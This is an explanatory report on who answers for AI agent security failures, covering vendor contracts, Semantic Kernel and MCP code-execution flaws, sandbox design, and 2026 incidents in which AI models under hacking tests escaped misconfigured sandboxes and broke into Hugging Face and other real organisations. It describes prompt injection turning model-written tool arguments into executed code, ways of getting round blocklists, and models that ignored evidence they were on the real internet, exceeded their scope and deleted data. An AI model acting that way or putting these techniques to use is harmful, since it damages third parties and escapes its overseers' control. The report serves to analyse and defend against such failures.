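A framework maker can fix a flaw without agreeing to pay for the damage it caused. Common open-source licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, provide software "as is", without a warranty, and disclaim the authors' liability for losses. A developer who downloads a free library under such a licence has no contractual promise that its tool calls are safe. A court might not uphold the disclaimer in every case.

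LangChain promises more for its hosted platform, LangSmith, than for its open-source code. In its *Shared responsibility model*, the company promises to secure the platform and its infrastructure, encrypt customers' data and keep daily backups. It commits to fixing critical flaws in less than two weeks and high-severity ones within 30 days. For its open-source code, it sets targets for assessing a report but no deadline for a fix.

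Customers remain responsible for their data and for "the agents you build", and they must keep payment card data off the platform. A support agent that handles refunds might easily record a card number, so the software firm would have to mask it before the record reached LangSmith.

The contracts contain much less about compensation. The table compares the 13 November 2025 version of LangChain's *Terms of Service* for its platform with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover businesses that use its models and related tools.

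| Term | LangChain | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | The paid platform will largely match its documentation | No general warranty; services come "as is" |
| Provider defends the customer against | Claims that the platform infringes intellectual property | Claims that paid use or its outputs infringe intellectual property |
| Customer defends the provider against | Claims resulting from customer data, including agents' inputs and outputs | Claims related to the customer's inputs, or to uses that break Anthropic's rules |
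| Limit on what either side pays | Twelve months' fees | Twelve months' fees |
| Exceptions to the limit | Indemnities, gross negligence, fraud, wilful misconduct and intentional misuse of confidential information | Indemnities |
| Losses that neither side covers | Lost profits and indirect losses | Lost profits, lost data and indirect losses |

Anthropic and LangChain each give an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages, for intellectual property claims, but neither gives one for an agent that pays the wrong person. Anthropic makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts and for judging whether outputs suit their purpose, including where a person should review them. LangChain forbids uses in which a failure could cause death, injury or environmental damage.

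Suppose the software firm runs the support agent on LangSmith and pays £5,000 a year. Over one weekend, fraudsters repeat the delivery-note trick and take £40,000. If the platform ran each call as documented, LangChain has kept its promise about quality. If the platform did not, the firm can demand a repair or, failing that, end the service and recover the fees for its unused months. For most other claims, including ordinary negligence, LangChain's liability is limited to £5,000. If one of the shop's customers sued LangChain, the firm might have to pay for LangChain's defence, because the terms count an agent's outputs as customer data.

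Users with free accounts get even less protection. LangChain gives them no warranty, and because they pay no fees, a liability limit of twelve months' fees comes to zero. LangChain has since revised its terms, but *LangChain Terms of Service*, a page on the contract-tracking service ConductAtlas, still showed the twelve-month limit in June 2026.

Limits like these are common in software contracts because a provider that charges £5,000 a year could not insure every payment its customers' agents might make. But the same limit applies whether the loss came from a check the developer left out or from the provider's own carelessness, unless that carelessness amounts to gross negligence. The contract therefore gives LangChain little financial reason to choose safer defaults, though protecting its reputation and keeping its customers may be stronger reasons.

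### The same pattern in coding tools

These terms are typical of other products too. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined fourteen policy documents for nine AI coding assistants and agent tools, as they stood on 12 February 2026. Two researchers independently read the documents and classified clauses on ownership, liability, data use and delegation. They found that providers consistently gave users the rights to the generated code but made them responsible for whether it was correct and lawful.

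The providers differed more on financial liability. Replit and the makers of Cursor required users to cover certain claims against the companies. JetBrains required the same for claims about users' inputs and outputs. OpenAI offered to indemnify business customers for outputs unless they had disabled or ignored relevant safety features. Anthropic's consumer terms capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid.

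Treude argues that these contracts treat whatever an agent does as the user's own act, however little the user supervised it. That made sense when a programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion, but it fits less well when an agent makes many changes in a row on its own. His study covers coding products, not agent libraries, and mixes consumer and business terms, so it cannot show how framework providers in general divide liability. Still, LangChain's and Anthropic's business terms follow much the same pattern.

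A provider can accept a duty in its documentation but use its contract to shift much of the cost of failure to customers. Replit, which hosts applications that customers build with its agent, accepts responsibility for the agent's security and promises "secure defaults". But Treude quotes Replit's terms as requiring users to cover any loss the company suffers from their use of the platform.

*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares such terms with the way the products work. Cursor's August 2026 terms make users responsible for evaluating every suggestion. If users let Cursor run code without review, they also accept the risk of outages and data loss. But Cursor also sells an agent feature that evaluates proposed code changes against the customer's criteria and records its approval. A customer can therefore pay Cursor to do the evaluation and still be responsible for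 it under Cursor's terms.

GitHub's terms for business customers are more relevant to someone building an agent. Farrag and Saber found that, under the heading "Shared Responsibility", GitHub accepts responsibility for its own commitments in the document and makes the customer "solely responsible for any application or agent you create".

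## Who answers when a tool call runs harmful code?

In 2026, two teams of researchers showed that an outsider could use an agent to run commands on the computer that hosts it. Microsoft found one such problem in Semantic Kernel, its own open-source agent framework, and fixed it. OX Security, which sells software security tools, reported another in the official MCP software development kits (SDKs), which developers use to connect agents to tool servers. According to OX Security, Anthropic replied that the SDKs were working as expected and that developers had to check their own inputs.

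### A search tool that executed its input

Semantic Kernel includes a tool that lets an agent search a set of records. Suppose the shop's support agent uses it to find collection points, and a customer asks which ones are in Leeds. The model calls the tool with "Leeds" as the city. The tool discards the records for other cities, then ranks the rest by how closely their meaning matches the request.

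In May 2026, Microsoft explained the flaw in the first of those steps. By default, the tool built a line of Python code containing the city and executed it. The model writes the city after reading the customer's message, and nothing stopped the city from containing code. An attacker who could influence the model's input could get it to supply a "city" that closed the comparison early and added a command, which the server would run. This is the same mistake as SQL injection, except that a language model passes on the attacker's text.

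Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen the danger, and before executing the line, the library checked that it had the expected form, searched it for names on a blocklist and removed Python's built-in functions. Microsoft's researchers got past all three defences with code that had the right form, used names that weren't on the blocklist and didn't need the built-in functions. In their demonstration, a single prompt to a hotel-finding agent opened the calculator on the machine running the agent. They concluded that blocklists are fragile in a language as flexible as Python, because a programmer can perform the same operation in many ways.

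The fix relies mainly on a list of what the filter may contain. The filter can now use only simple elements such as comparisons and arithmetic, call only approved functions and refer only to the record it is checking. Developers get this protection by upgrading to version 1.39.4 of the Python package, without rewriting their agents.

The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-26030 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The code-hosting site GitHub issued the number, and the official record (Microsoft's *GitHub*, 2026) appeared on 10 March, about two months before the full explanation. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.9 out of 10 for severity, but knew of no attacks and thought them unlikely. The May explanation shows that an ordinary search tool could be enough to expose an agent. The March record, however, describes an application that lets users submit filter strings, so a developer whose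 agent had no such feature might reasonably have thought it was safe.

The March record also included a workaround, which was to avoid using the in-memory store (the component that holds the searchable records) in production. Microsoft described the problem as one of agent architecture and tool design and changed the library, although it could have argued that developers should never have used that component in a live product. It also advised developers to treat any argument the model can influence as if an attacker had written it, which its own framework had failed to do.

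Some developers had to do more than upgrade. Microsoft told them to work out how long each agent had run a vulnerable version, look for signs of an attack during that time and, if they found any, replace the credentials the agent could reach. Microsoft supplied search queries to help, but as a library publisher it could not inspect its users' machines.

### A protocol that starts programs

MCP has several ways for an agent to communicate with a tool server. One of them, stdio (standard input/output), is for servers that run on the same computer as the agent. The developer writes a command in the configuration, such as one that starts Python with a particular script. The SDK runs the command, and the agent then exchanges messages with the program it started.

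OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* shows that the SDK will run any command it receives. The SDK returns a connection if the command starts an MCP server, but if the command deletes files instead, it returns an error only after the files are gone. This does little harm when the developer writes the command, but some applications let other people supply it. If the support agent had a settings page where staff could add a tool server by typing a command, any outsider who reached that page could take over the machine.

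OX Security found products with roughly this design. LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM, had a settings page that anyone could use without logging in, and 915 copies of LangFlow were reachable from the public internet. Letta AI, a platform for building agents, showed users only remote connections, but its servers still accepted a stdio command if someone altered the request in transit.

Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, let the agent edit its MCP configuration file. An attacker could therefore use prompt injection to make the agent add a harmful server, which would start without the user's approval. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* reports that Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini-CLI and GitHub Copilot had a similar weakness, but each required at least one click from the user before changing the file. OX Security objects that users may click without knowing what the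 change does.

### What the makers replied

OX Security first contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes his own secure gateway for agents. According to the post, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was an explicit part of how stdio servers work and that the design "does represent a secure default". OX Security published its findings on 15 April. Its *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected".

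In another statement, which appears in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, Anthropic rejects the report because a user has to approve the change to the configuration file. This is a reasonable answer for a code editor that asks before each edit, but it does not fit LangFlow, where the attacker supplied the command and nobody else had to approve it.

After the report, Anthropic changed its security policy to say that developers should use stdio adapters with caution. According to ITPro, the company again made developers responsible for securing their code. OX Security's researchers replied that "developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them could not each be expected to find and fix the same problem.

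Other makers agreed with Anthropic. LangChain, whose adapter library passes commands to the MCP SDK, also called the behaviour expected and said application developers must check untrusted input. The maintainers of FastMCP, another library for building MCP software, pointed out that starting a program is part of the specification. OX Security lists thirteen projects that rejected its report, including some from Amazon and NVIDIA. Each project gave at least one of three reasons: users are supposed to be able to run code, the library only carries messages and its users must secure their own products, or a sandbox contains the damage. OX Security accepts that a sandbox can protect other users' data, but notes that an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency.

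It is also unclear which organisation should answer for the design. OX Security describes Anthropic as the protocol's maintainer, but Anthropic had already donated MCP when OX Security made contact. Tom's Hardware dates the donation to December 2025, a month earlier.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* says that a malicious stdio server can already run any code "by virtue of being run", so the SDK does not try to defend the agent's side against it. The maintainers add that stdio "is not a sandbox" and that anyone who runs servers with reduced privileges must enforce the isolation. They do accept reports of injection flaws and sandbox escapes in the official SDKs. This reasoning works when a developer installs a bad server, but it does not cover LangFlow's flaw, which let a stranger choose which program to start.

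### How many systems were at risk?

OX Security estimates that the problem affects software with more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The download figure is a poor measure of how many systems an attacker could enter. The flyingpenguin post gives 73 million downloads for the MCP Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many models, and 22 million for FastMCP. These add up to 152 million, so OX's figure is probably their sum. Anyone who installed one of the products along with the SDK would then be counted twice. Most importantly, an outsider cannot exploit the problem in an application that uses the SDK with a fixed command.

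The figure of 200,000 is also an estimate. OX Security identified 7,374 public servers through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Its firmest evidence is that it ran commands on six live services with paying customers. It also got a test server with a harmful design into nine of the eleven MCP marketplaces it tried, because those marketplaces failed to check what they list.

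OX Security counts more than ten vulnerabilities with CVE numbers. Its main page lists two products, Bisheng and Jaaz, under the same CVE number, but the advisory corrects this and lists twelve different numbers. The two pages describe the following responses.

| Product | Response by its makers |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Fixed, with version 1.83.7 as the first stable release to include the fix |
| DocsGPT | Fixed on its official website; the advisory still lists the latest downloadable version as affected |
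| Letta AI | Fixed on its official website; the advisory lists all downloadable versions as affected |
| Bisheng | Marked as patched on the main page, but the advisory still lists all versions as affected |
| Upsonic | Added a warning for developers |
| LangFlow, GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Fay, Langchain-Chatchat, Jaaz, Windsurf | No fix listed |

For DocsGPT and Letta AI, the risk appears to depend on who hosts the software. Each company fixed its own servers, but the advisory still lists self-hosted copies as vulnerable. Some of these entries may be out of date. LangFlow's maintainers were slower to respond. OX Security reported the flaw on 11 January, and they acknowledged it on 18 March.

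LiteLLM's makers accepted the fault in their own product. In the company's notice, *Security Update*, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) stressed that an attacker needed a valid LiteLLM key, and after the fix would also need an administrator's role. OSV's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026), a vulnerability record published on 8 May, covers two LiteLLM functions for previewing an MCP server before saving it, both of which ran whatever command the request contained. Cybersecurity Help's *OS Command Injection in LiteLLM* lists this flaw as one that attackers are using. According to the developer site tech-for-dev, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 9 June. By then the fixed version had been available for at least a month.

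### Is starting a program a flaw?

Anthropic's best argument is that a transport for local programs has to start them. The SDK also cannot confirm that a program is an MCP server until the program is running and can respond, so this design makes it hard to avoid running the command before the check, which is what OX Security complains about.

Ben Hirschberg, chief technology officer of the security company ARMO, developed the argument in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (Hirschberg, 2026), six days after OX Security published its research. He accepts that the research is sound and that the affected products had real bugs, but notes that many common programming tools run commands they find in configuration files. Jupyter, a program for writing and running code in notebooks, has started programs this way since about 2015, and few people would call that a systemic vulnerability.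 In his view, OX Security singled out MCP because Anthropic's name attracts attention. Hirschberg recommends tools that watch programs as they run over a change to the SDK. ARMO, like OX Security, sells security software, and its products include tools of this kind.

He illustrates the difference between a flaw and designed behaviour with Git, the program that developers use to track changes to code. Git runs scripts kept in a folder called "hooks", and developers rely on this. In 2024, researchers found that a specially made project could write its own script into that folder while someone was copying it, and Git would then run the script. That was a flaw, because it let a stranger put a file in a folder that only the owner should control. By the same test, the flaw in LangFlow was the page that let strangers fill in the command, while the MCP feature that ran it was working as designed.

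Hirschberg prefers to compare how well each tool checks that a person has approved a command. Direnv, which loads settings when a developer enters a folder, asks for approval again whenever the settings file changes. Claude Desktop and Cursor ask for approval of each MCP server and need a restart before the server runs. A development container in VS Code can run a command on the developer's machine without asking at all. He therefore places MCP in the middle and suggests it could copy direnv.

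Hirschberg's comparison is convincing for a programmer's own computer, but he identifies its main weakness. The older tools were designed on the assumption that a person reads the configuration before the software acts on it, whereas a coding agent can write to those files after reading a malicious web page. He concludes that every tool of this kind needs better checks and that Anthropic has no special duty to go first. However, Git and Jupyter are older than today's agents, while Anthropic designed MCP to connect models to tools, so its designers had much more reason to expect that a model might one day edit the configuration.

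### Would OX Security's changes have worked?

OX Security proposed four changes, which the flyingpenguin post lists:

- Applications would start only servers described in a manifest, a file that declares what may run, instead of accepting any command.
- The SDK would block high-risk programs by default.
- Developers would have to turn on a "dangerous mode" before using a command whose arguments can change.
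- Marketplaces would require each server to have a security manifest signed by a verified developer.

Most developers would have to install a new version of the SDKs to get a fix, as they did with Semantic Kernel, so OX Security is too optimistic in saying that a single change would instantly protect every product built on them. A stricter SDK would also break products that let their users add tools freely. Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, told ITPro that Anthropic's refusal suggested the problem was hard to fix without losing functions.

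Restricting which programs can run could also fail. Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, allowed only certain programs and removed special characters. OX Security bypassed these restrictions in one step because one of the permitted programs can run other commands. OX takes this as proof that developers cannot solve the problem alone. But it is at least as good an argument against OX's own proposal for a list of permitted programs in the SDK, which would have the same weakness if it allowed the same program. Microsoft's failed blocklist shows that a framework provider can make this kind of mistake too.

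The "dangerous mode" is the most practical idea, but the SDK receives commands as text and cannot distinguish one a developer wrote from one a stranger typed into a form. It would therefore have to require the mode for every command outside a list the developer had fixed in advance, which would be a small inconvenience for most products. A careless developer could still turn the mode on, but LangFlow's developers would have had to state in their own code that they were allowing unsafe commands.

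### What separated the two cases

| Question | Semantic Kernel's search filter | MCP's stdio transport |
|---|---|---|
| Could an outsider's text reach execution under default settings? | Yes, through an argument the model wrote | Only if an application let an outsider supply or change the command |
| Could the application developer have known? | Only by studying the framework's code | Yes, from the documentation and the name of the setting |
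| Who could fix it for everyone? | Microsoft | The SDK maintainers could add a safeguard, but each application had to decide who may choose a command |

Accountability depends most on the default settings. A developer who gave a Semantic Kernel agent the standard search tool had done nothing unusual, and the framework turned the customer's words into code, so Microsoft was clearly accountable. With MCP, an outsider could reach the command only if someone built a page, a preview function or an editing agent that connected them to it. LangFlow's and Windsurf's developers were accountable for the connections they had added.

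The information available to developers supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. The setting that OX Security complains about is called "command", both in the MCP SDK and in LangChain's adapter. Cantina, a security company, notes that the specification describes launching the server as a subprocess, and that the project's official guidance lists arbitrary code execution as a direct risk of local servers. OX Security's claim that developers saw no warning signs is therefore hard to accept. Still, the guidance is mainly about installing a malicious server, and developers who use MCP through several layers of other software may never read it. ITPro reports that OX Security's own researchers first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, then blamed LangChain's adapter, and only later traced it to the MCP code.

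Other researchers had been reporting similar flaws for months before OX Security published its findings. Its advisory lists five from 2025 and 2026, in products including Cursor and LibreChat. When many separate teams make the same mistake with the same function, the function's design is probably part of the cause, even if it works as intended. Anthropic could reasonably deny that stdio was broken, but that did not settle whether it should be so easy to misuse.

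The MCP project could also have released a warning or an extra setting in every SDK language at about the same time. Under its security policy, the maintainers of one SDK check whether a reported flaw affects the others, so that they can release fixes together. CoSAI's role list would support asking a framework provider to do that much.

A policy that excuses designed behaviour can also reward framework providers for leaving out safety checks. Semantic Kernel's developers had written a check, so when it failed, nobody could say that running the attacker's code was intended. The MCP SDKs had no such check. A provider that never tries to limit what its software will run can therefore reject a vulnerability report more easily than one that tries and makes a mistake.

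Kale (2026), who has built agent systems on MCP for two years, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the protocol's 28 July revision moved security enforcement from the protocol to developers and the machines they run. The main improvements he describes are for remote connections, logins and user interfaces, and none changes how the SDK starts a local program.

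## Who answers for the sandbox?

Some projects that rejected OX Security's report said a sandbox would contain the damage. This is true only if someone has supplied a suitable sandbox, switched it on and kept its exceptions narrow, and different parties often do those jobs.

### What a sandbox has to limit

The shop's agent writes a script to compare a courier's spreadsheet with the orders. The script only needs to read two files and write a third, but text hidden in the spreadsheet may have influenced what the model wrote.

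NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists the limits that the chip maker's red team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, recommends for coding agents. It treats three as mandatory:

- The agent's code should not contact arbitrary network addresses, because an attacker could use the connection to steal data or control the machine.
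- It should not write files outside its working folder, because computers run some of those files automatically.
- It should never write to the agent's configuration files, even inside that folder, because they can contain commands that the agent product later runs outside the sandbox.

NVIDIA's rule on configuration files would require the user to edit the file by hand, so the click of approval that Claude Code and Cursor accept for such changes would not satisfy it. For other exceptions, NVIDIA wants a fresh approval every time, because an attacker could exploit a stored one.

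NVIDIA also recommends starting the sandbox without any passwords or keys and adding only those the task needs, because code that runs on a developer's machine often inherits the ones stored there. A sandbox that runs for weeks collects old code, data and keys, so NVIDIA advises deleting it after each task or rebuilding it on a schedule. It makes the provider of the agent tool responsible for managing the sandbox's lifetime and asks the organisation using the tool to set its own policy. It doesn't say which party should apply most of the other limits.

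### Four kinds of sandbox

Developers can enforce these limits at several levels. The table shows who usually does what, although one company may do all of it.

| Kind | Examples | Who supplies it | Who switches it on | Who sets exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks inside the application | Lists of permitted commands | Framework provider or application developer | Framework provider through its defaults, or the developer | Developer, and users who approve requests |
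| Operating-system restrictions | Seatbelt on macOS, AppContainer on Windows, Bubblewrap on Linux | Maker of the operating system or an open-source project | Developer of the agent product | Developer, with the deploying organisation adding its own bans |
| Containers | Docker | Publisher of the container software or a cloud host | Whoever sets up the machine | Whoever writes the container's configuration |
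| Virtual machines | Full virtual machines, Kata Containers | Cloud host or publisher of the virtualisation software | Platform operator, or the developer on their own machines | The account holder, within what the host allows |

Checks inside the application are the easiest to build, but they have no control once a command starts another program. When the model requests to run the comparison script, the framework can read the command, find Python on its list of permitted programs and approve it. The operating system then starts Python as a separate process, called a subprocess, which can open files and network connections without going through the framework. If the script starts a program that isn't on the list, the framework's check never runs. NVIDIA says attackers commonly get around such lists by reaching a forbidden tool through a permitted one, which is also how OX Security defeated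 Flowise's restrictions.

Operating-system restrictions avoid this problem because they cover a process and everything it starts. However, all the examples in the second and third rows share the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, so code that exploits a kernel flaw could escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so NVIDIA recommends one where possible and says the added delay is often modest compared with the time spent waiting for the model.

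The companies that supply the strongest isolation usually know the least about the application. Apple maintains Seatbelt without knowing which agents run inside it, and a cloud host can keep two customers apart without knowing whether the courier's spreadsheet should leave the machine. The developer and the deploying organisation therefore have to set the exceptions to the isolation. NVIDIA suggests that the organisation ban access to its most sensitive files in a way that no employee can override. The agent could work freely in its own folder and perform a short list of other operations, and a person would have to approve anything else.

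### What happens if nobody chooses

Agent products differ in how much isolation a developer gets by default. A developer who makes no choice relies on the provider's isolation in Strands Shell and Amazon's AgentCore Runtime, but may have none in OpenAI's Agents SDK or Microsoft's Agent Framework, where sandboxing is optional.

A sandbox that is on by default may still cover only part of the agent. According to NVIDIA, many agent products isolate only their command-line tools. They often run other things outside the sandbox, including hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) and the programs that start MCP servers. File-editing tools may also run outside it, restricted only by the application's own checks. A developer who reads that a product is sandboxed still has to find out which parts the sandbox covers.

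The framework provider is best placed to close this gap, because it decides where each part runs. A developer could put the whole agent in a virtual machine instead, but would then have to work out which files and connections the agent needs.

### A sandbox that worked and still failed

Microsoft described a second Semantic Kernel flaw, CVE-2026-25592, when it explained the search-filter flaw. Semantic Kernel has a plugin that sends Python code written by the agent to Azure Container Apps, a Microsoft cloud service that runs the code in an isolated session. The agent runs on a different machine, the host. The plugin's upload and download functions, which move files between the host and the session, also run on the host.

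In the .NET version of the library, Microsoft's developers accidentally marked the download function as a tool the model could call, so the framework described it to the model along with the other tools. The model could choose where on the host to save a file, and the library did not check the location. An attacker who influenced the model through prompt injection could place a harmful file on the host and eventually take over the machine, even though the isolation in Azure had held. In both the .NET and Python versions, the upload function accepted any file on the host, including stored keys, and copied it into the sandbox.

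Microsoft removed the marking and made the download function check that files go only to permitted folders. Developers get these changes by upgrading to version 1.71.0 of the .NET library. Microsoft describes the similar protection for uploads as opt-in, so developers who use the upload function in their own code have to turn it on.

Microsoft accepted that the fault lay in the design of its framework. It also supplied the sandbox, so it had no separate supplier with whom to dispute responsibility. Such a supplier could have correctly said that its isolation worked. The application developer had run the agent's code in isolation, as most responsibility models ask. A developer could have found the download function by inspecting the list of tools sent to the model, but had little reason to look. The framework provider wrote the function and decided who could call it, so it would have been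 accountable whoever supplied the sandbox.

CoSAI's framework assigns isolation to platform providers in one place and to framework providers in another. One way to reconcile the two is to hold the platform provider responsible for keeping code inside the sandbox, and the framework provider responsible for any function it supplies that moves data in or out.

### OpenAI's own test environment

Sandboxes failed on a larger scale in tests that AI companies used to measure how well their models could hack. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. Accountability is complicated because, although each company had trained its model and decided to run it, only OpenAI's first incident happened in an environment that the company had built and run itself.

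OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended the sandboxes to have no direct internet access, but let agents install software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own machines. The models exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in search of answers to the test.

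According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. They also used an account at an unnamed storage company and broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud host. The application did not require a login. Modal said that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". As in the Semantic Kernel case, the isolation could work while something on the customer's side let an attacker in.

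Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI found the link on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day and announced it publicly the next day. In its first disclosure, later updated, OpenAI (2026) said it had reported the Artifactory flaws to JFrog and was contacting the owners of other services that its models had used.

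OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that some early signals should have led to a faster response. It did not try to pass the blame to JFrog. JFrog had to fix its product, but OpenAI had chosen to rely on it as part of its containment.

OpenAI had also chosen the test and the software around the model. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. In later experiments, OpenAI found that using the ChatGPT harness and system prompt could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. This supports the view that whoever supplies the harness shares responsibility for an agent's behaviour, although OpenAI had deliberately left these protections out.

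Having one company in every role did not ensure that anyone stopped the test. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI took Artifactory offline after a failure in early July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders responding to that failure did not know how significant the earlier activity was. OpenAI says its system for monitoring models' written reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

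OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also moved the affected type of research workload into small virtual machines and removed Artifactory from that environment. More than a dozen US state attorneys general have asked the company to preserve documents about the incident, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*.

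### Tests in another company's environment

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three intrusions among 141,006 test runs. All three involved an environment built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet.

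In one incident, a Claude model attacked a real company with the same name as the test's fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Another model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. A third model broke into another company's application. Anthropic found the incidents on 24 July and contacted the three organisations on 27 July. The first two it reached had not noticed the attacks, the earliest of which dated from April.

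In September, Anthropic reported a fourth intrusion, from January, which it had found in records that its first search missed. It also disclosed that the model that attacked the company with the matching name had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. By then Anthropic had told all the affected parties.

Irregular's other customers had similar problems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website and used credentials it found to operate the site. The next day, Meta said that one of its models had exploited a flaw in a third-party service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Meta told Gizmodo that it did not know about this until Irregular informed it. Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, later that month.

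| Company | How it explained the open connection | How it learned of the problem | What it accepted or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A misunderstanding with Irregular and a misconfiguration that neither had noticed | Its own review | Both companies could have checked and monitored more; Anthropic would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible |
| OpenAI | A misconfiguration of the test environment | Irregular told it | A review of how it agrees scope, isolation and incident reporting with outside testers |
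| Meta | A misconfiguration by Irregular | Irregular told it | A full retrospective |
| Irregular | Internet access left available unintentionally | Anthropic told it | "Human oversight" in choosing the fictional name; clearer records of each test's setup |

Meta blames its supplier, while Anthropic's explanation suggests that the customer and supplier had not properly agreed how the test would run. Irregular's plan to document each setup with its customers to avoid future misunderstandings supports Anthropic's version. Neither Meta nor Anthropic says whose job it was to confirm that the connection was closed.

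Irregular was responsible for the environment it had been hired to build. But the AI companies knew most about what their models could do, and they had agreed to run them with fewer safeguards. Before starting, they could also have asked for proof that the sandbox was closed. Anthropic's willingness to treat the fixes as its own responsibility is therefore more convincing than Meta's emphasis on Irregular's mistake.

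Irregular's account also drew criticism. Irregular said the problem came from a single test scenario and that the disclosures did not describe "materially separate incidents", but Anthropic had described three scenarios, only one of which involved a matching company name. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that incidents with a shared cause are still separate. He also points out that Irregular named nobody as responsible for the fixes and gave no dates for them. Irregular says it made sure affected parties received notice, but neither it nor its customers had said publicly whether they had told regulators.

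In a letter to Meta on 7 August, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked for many of the missing details. She wanted a time-stamped account of the incident, including when Meta told the victims, and asked who at the company could approve running a model with reduced safeguards. She gave Meta until 7 September to reply.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had instead opened the internet connection on purpose, so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. It told the agents which simulated networks they could attack but not how they could use the internet. The institute identified 19 unsanctioned actions, two by an OpenAI model and the rest by another company's. It stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. It told The Record that it had found no harm and had notified the people and platforms affected.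 The institute had made the exception itself, so it was clearly accountable for the consequences.

### How the incidents changed the division of duties

Anthropic at first described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model. In September it withdrew that view and concluded that its models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. On this account, the builder of the environment and the company that ordered the test both answer for the open connection, while the model provider also answers for how the model behaved outside the sandbox. Anthropic both ordered the test and provided the model, which would not be true of a business testing someone else's model.

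Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to:

- block internet access by default and verify this before every evaluation
- have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins
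- confirm that each task has a solution
- tell the model what it must not access, rather than only telling it that it has no access
- monitor each run as it happens and end it if the model exceeds its scope.

Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes too far. These duties are much more specific than the general responsibility models, and they make the tester responsible for checking the connection. However, they do not make anyone responsible for telling an outside organisation that a model has broken into its systems.

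## Who answers for credentials and connected services?

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach from one machine, but it does little once the agent presents a valid key to an outside service. The agent's access there depends on the key's permissions, which several parties influence.

### Three ways to give an agent authority

The simplest method is a stored key. The shop asks the payment company for a key, a long string of characters, and the software firm puts it in the agent's settings. Anyone who has the key can use it, often until someone cancels it. The connected service decides which limits a key can have, and some services offer none. Writing for Prisma, which sells hosted databases, Datta (2026) explains in *Railway's security incident* that anyone with a Prisma Postgres connection string can read and write the whole database.

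Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases, gives its customers more choice. According to Railway's *Public API*, an account token gives access to everything its owner can access, a workspace token to one workspace, and a project token to one environment in one project, such as the test version of a website. The type of token determines where it works but not what it can do there. On Railway's forum, mariocodesforfun asked in *API token read only access* whether a token could be read-only. Another customer later wrote that such a token would give "a little more peace of mind" when using Railway with AI agents.

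The second method is a delegated login. The user signs in at the connected service and approves a list of permissions, and the service gives the application a token that carries only those permissions. Under Railway's *Scopes and user consent*, the user picks which workspaces or projects to share, and the token never allows more than the user's role does. The sample token in Railway's *Login and tokens* expires after an hour, but an application can also request a refresh token to keep its access. According to Railway's *Authorized Apps*, users can remove the application, which ends all its tokens at once.

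Thirdly, an organisation can give the agent its own account, as it would a new employee. The service then logs the agent's actions under the agent's name, and an administrator can close the account without locking anyone else out. According to a reply in the forum thread, Railway's tokens should inherit the access of the user who creates them, so a company could invite a separate user with a limited role and create the agent's token from that account.

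| | Stored key | Delegated login | Agent's own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
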